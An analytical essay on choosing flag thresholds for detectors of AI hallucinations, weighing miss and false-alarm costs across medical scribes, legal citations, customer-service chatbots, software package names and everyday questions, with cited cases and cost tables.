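Automated checkers, like other detectors, trade missed errors against false alarms. On legal excerpts with planted errors, an agent using GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors with a precision of 41%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 caught 63% with a precision of 76%. If each flag corresponds to one citation, the false alarm rates were about 40% for the GPT-5 agent and 6% for Claude Code. At GPT-5.1's base rate, the GPT-5 agent is the better choice if a miss is between about 22 and 55 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range Claude Code is better, and above it a lawyer would do better to check every citation.

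### Errors in AI-written medical notes

AI scribes listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's note. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had doctors review 356 drafts from a 2024 pilot in California. The doctors found hallucinations in 41 drafts (11.5%) and rated nine of these as a serious risk to the patient if left uncorrected. Across all error types, 19 drafts contained serious errors, including an instruction to take aspirin that the doctor had never given. The doctors were rating drafts of their own notes and may have overlooked some errors.

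The most common problem was omitted information, which affected 18% of drafts and was serious in seven. Flags on the text would not have revealed these omissions. To catch them, a detector would have to compare the note with the recording and mark what was missing.

Setting a threshold for flags on single statements requires a base rate of false content per statement. In simulated medication histories, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* found 46 errors in 2,160 recorded items. Ten were omissions, and the other 36 (1.7% of all items) had false content. In one of these, the scribe recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

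Patient harm from AI scribes is harder to document than errors in their drafts. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that nine of 20 approved scribes had invented content in procurement tests and 12 had recorded the wrong drug. Officials replied that nobody had reported any harm to patients among the roughly 5,000 doctors involved, according to Gluckstein's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. Doctors may be catching the errors, but a false diagnosis in a record could also harm a patient years later, when nobody connects the harm with the scribe.

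Checking times are just as uncertain. The doctors in California took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form about each note, but that doesn't measure how long they needed to find an error. A doctor who remembers the appointment might confirm a flagged statement in a few seconds, while a colleague who reads the note later may have to call the patient. Either way, *Transforming Cardiology with AI* says the clinician is fully responsible for whatever they sign. The patient bears most of the harm from a missed error.

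### Customer service, everyday questions and software

The best-known customer service error led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the company's website against another.

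This error was unusually expensive. Most wrong answers from a service chatbot probably waste a few minutes or lead to a second call, and a company could estimate the average cost from its own complaints and refunds.

Some wrong answers to everyday questions cause the reader no loss. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes a chatbot in China that invented a university campus and told the user it would pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan, but the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim, partly because the false answer hadn't affected his decisions.

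Other errors harm people who never saw the answer. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes a Munich ruling against Google, whose AI summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The publishers could lose customers, even though a reader who believed the summary might lose little. OpenAI's figures for its own chatbots suggest that from under 1% to 4.5% of claims are false when the chatbots answer everyday questions with web search.

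In software, a model may recommend a package (a ready-made piece of code) that doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails and the programmer loses a couple of minutes. But an attacker could register the invented name and fill the package with malicious code, and then the installation would succeed. Suppose a failed installation wastes two minutes, and one invented name in 1,000 leads to an attack that takes a 40-hour week to repair. The average loss per invented name is then about 4.4 minutes, more than half of it from the rare attack. If looking up a name takes one minute, the threshold for flagging it is a 23% chance that it's invented.

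### Thresholds by domain

The next table gives an illustrative cost ratio and threshold for each domain. The ratio is the net cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Every ratio and threshold depends on at least one assumed figure.

| Domain | Base rate | Cost of a check | Loss from an undetected error | Cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (AI-written notes) | 1.7% of items (measured in simulations) | 1 minute (assumed) | 99 minutes (share of serious errors measured, time assumed) | 98 | 1.0% |
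| Law (citations) | Under 0.1% to 11% (measured) | $58 (hourly rate measured, ten minutes assumed) | $3,000 (measured, but only for penalised filings) | 50 | 1.9% |
| Customer service | 5% (assumed) | C$1.50 (assumed) | C$33 (damages measured, frequency assumed) | 21 | 4.6% |
| Software (package names) | 5% (assumed) | 1 minute (assumed) | 4.4 minutes (assumed) | 3.4 | 23% |
| Everyday questions | Under 1% to 4.5% (measured) | 2 minutes (assumed) | 6 minutes (assumed) | 2 | 33% |

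The estimate for medicine is based on the assumption that a serious hallucination causes a loss equivalent to a working day of seven and a half hours and that the others cause none. For customer service, the assumption is that one wrong answer in 20 costs as much as the one Moffatt received. For everyday questions, it is that one wrong answer in ten wastes an hour.

In medicine, the break-even point for checking is below the base rate, so an item of average risk is already worth checking. A detector can still save time by showing which items are safe to skip. With the low threshold in the running example, about 0.4% of unflagged items would be wrong, so the doctor could skip them. With the high threshold, about 1.0% would be wrong, which is right at the break-even point, so skipping them would gain the doctor almost nothing. In law, the comparison depends on the model. A lawyer using GPT-5.1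 should check every citation that a detector hasn't cleared, while one using a model that invents fewer than one in 1,000 citations might check only the flagged ones for invented sources.

The table below shows how the thresholds change with the assumptions. The starting figures are for an expert reader in medicine, law and software, and for a layperson in the other two domains. We assume that a layperson takes three times as long as an expert to check a statement, and that an hour of a layperson's time is worth the same as an hour of an expert's.

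| Domain | Starting threshold | Miss costs half as much | Miss costs twice as much | Expert reads | Layperson reads | Later check catches 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 5% |
| Law | 1.9% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.8% | 10% |
| Customer service | 4.6% | 9.2% | 2.3% | 1.5% | 4.6% | 23% |
| Software | 23% | 45% | 11% | 23% | 68% | No flags |
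| Everyday questions | 33% | 67% | 17% | 11% | 33% | No flags |

At a 5% base rate, the low threshold in the running example is better than the high one if the break-even probability is below 19%. In medicine and law it is below 19% in every column, so a team could choose the low threshold without knowing the costs precisely, as long as readers check the flags. The $3,000 in law applies only to errors that a court penalises, so the case for the low threshold there is weaker than it looks. If one invented citation in ten led to a penalty and the others did no harm, the break-even probability would rise to 19%. In software and everyday questions, the better setting depends on costs that nobody has measured well.

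Although laypeople need warnings most, the thresholds in the layperson column would give them fewer flags than experts get, because each check takes them longer. But experts notice some errors without a flag, which makes flags less valuable to them. If an expert in customer service noticed half of the unflagged errors, the expert threshold would rise from 1.5% to 3.1%, much closer to the layperson's 4.6%.

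A later check justifies a higher threshold only if it happens before the error does damage. An assistant checking every citation before filing would meet that condition. The opposing lawyer in Williams found the errors only after the brief had been filed, and that discovery led to the penalty. A later check can also miss the error. Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking and asked about the size of the discount, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about claiming it afterwards.

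### High stakes and ignored flags

The earlier tables support the common advice to set a low threshold when stakes are high, if readers check every flag. The next table shows the total loss per 1,000 statements in the running example without that assumption, for the usual cost ratio of 20 and the ratio of 98 from medicine. One false alarm counts as one unit of loss.

| Setting and share of flags checked | Ratio of 20 | Ratio of 98 |
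|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, 90% checked | about 365 | about 1,460 |
| High threshold, 90% checked | about 650 | about 3,145 |
| Low threshold, 30% checked | about 790 | about 3,750 |

If readers check 90% of flags at either setting, the low threshold is much better, and its advantage grows with the stakes. If the extra false alarms reduce checking to 30%, the low threshold is worse than the high one at both ratios. Because checking has fallen by more than half, higher stakes widen the gap between the last two rows, from about 140 units to about 610.

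Readers might check more when the stakes are higher, which would support the low threshold, but there is little evidence on this. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared high-stakes and low-stakes subjects in one experiment. Court records suggest that the threat of a penalty isn't enough to make lawyers check. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that Charlotin's database held about 712 decisions in December 2025. Ten months later it held three times as many, despite the published fines. But some of the growth must come from wider use of AI, and lawyers who check their citations never appear in the database.

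Doctors also vary in how much they edit. In the California pilot, the average share of words that a doctor changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and 15% of notes went into the record without any edits. Doctors may have read some of these unedited notes and found nothing to change, since those who reviewed drafts found nothing wrong with 68% of them. So a hospital can't tell from edits alone whether its doctors would act on more flags.

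Where the stakes are high and readers ignore flags, an organisation can make the check compulsory instead of moving the threshold. Ontario's auditor recommended that scribe software require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note. In Williams, the court said that if the same lawyer wrote the replacement brief, it had to include a signed statement that the lawyer had read every case cited. A lawyer who signs a false statement to a court faces consequences, but doctors may come to click a confirmation button out of habit, as they do with many medication alerts.

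### Who should set the ratio

The people who choose a threshold often pay for only some of its effects. Suppose a flag on a service chatbot's answer leads the customer to phone the company. The call costs C$1.50 in customer time and C$5 in staff time (both assumed), and an undetected error costs C$33 on average, as before. The best threshold depends on whether the calculation includes the customer's costs, the company's or both.

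| Whose costs count | Cost of a check | Loss from an undetected error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that compensates one loss in ten | C$5.00 | C$3.30 | No flags |
| Company that compensates every loss | C$5.00 | C$33 | 15% |
| Customer who gets no compensation | C$1.50 | C$33 | 4.6% |
| Company and customer together | C$6.50 | C$33 | 20% |

A company that rarely pays for its chatbot's errors has no financial reason to show flags, apart from protecting its reputation. Full liability mostly fixes this but can lead to too many flags, because the company still ignores the customer's time. Customers would also choose too many, because they ignore the cost of staff. The best threshold overall is higher than either side would choose under full liability, so letting users set it wouldn't solve the problem.

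Courts disagree about who should bear the loss. The tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website. The Munich court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves. According to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), a Hamburg court also held Grok's operator liable after the chatbot falsely said that an association had received government money. The Hangzhou court instead required the user to prove both fault and actual harm, so developers there have less financial reason to reduce misses.

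If a warning protected a company from liability, the company could flag nearly everything and leave users to do the checking. The Munich ruling makes that strategy less attractive, at least for general notices. It didn't concern flags on particular statements, and a court might be more lenient if the company had marked the false sentence.

For professional products, the law firm or hospital using the product is a better candidate for setting the ratio. A law firm pays for its lawyers' checking time and for many of the penalties, so it has reason to weigh both, and a hospital is in a similar position. But neither bears the whole loss. The clients in Couvrette lost their claims (the court suspected one of them of helping to generate the false citations), and patients are harmed by wrong doses. A firm or hospital should therefore add those losses to its own when it sets the threshold, and a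 regulator or professional body could cap the threshold for the most dangerous kinds of statement, such as drug doses.

For consumer products, the company usually has to choose a default threshold, because most users won't set one. It should count users' losses in full, whether or not a court would make it compensate them, and publish the ratio it used along with the measured hit rate. Users with more at stake could then choose a lower threshold. But users shouldn't be able to raise it for accusations against named people or businesses, because the accusation would harm those accused, not the reader who wants fewer flags.
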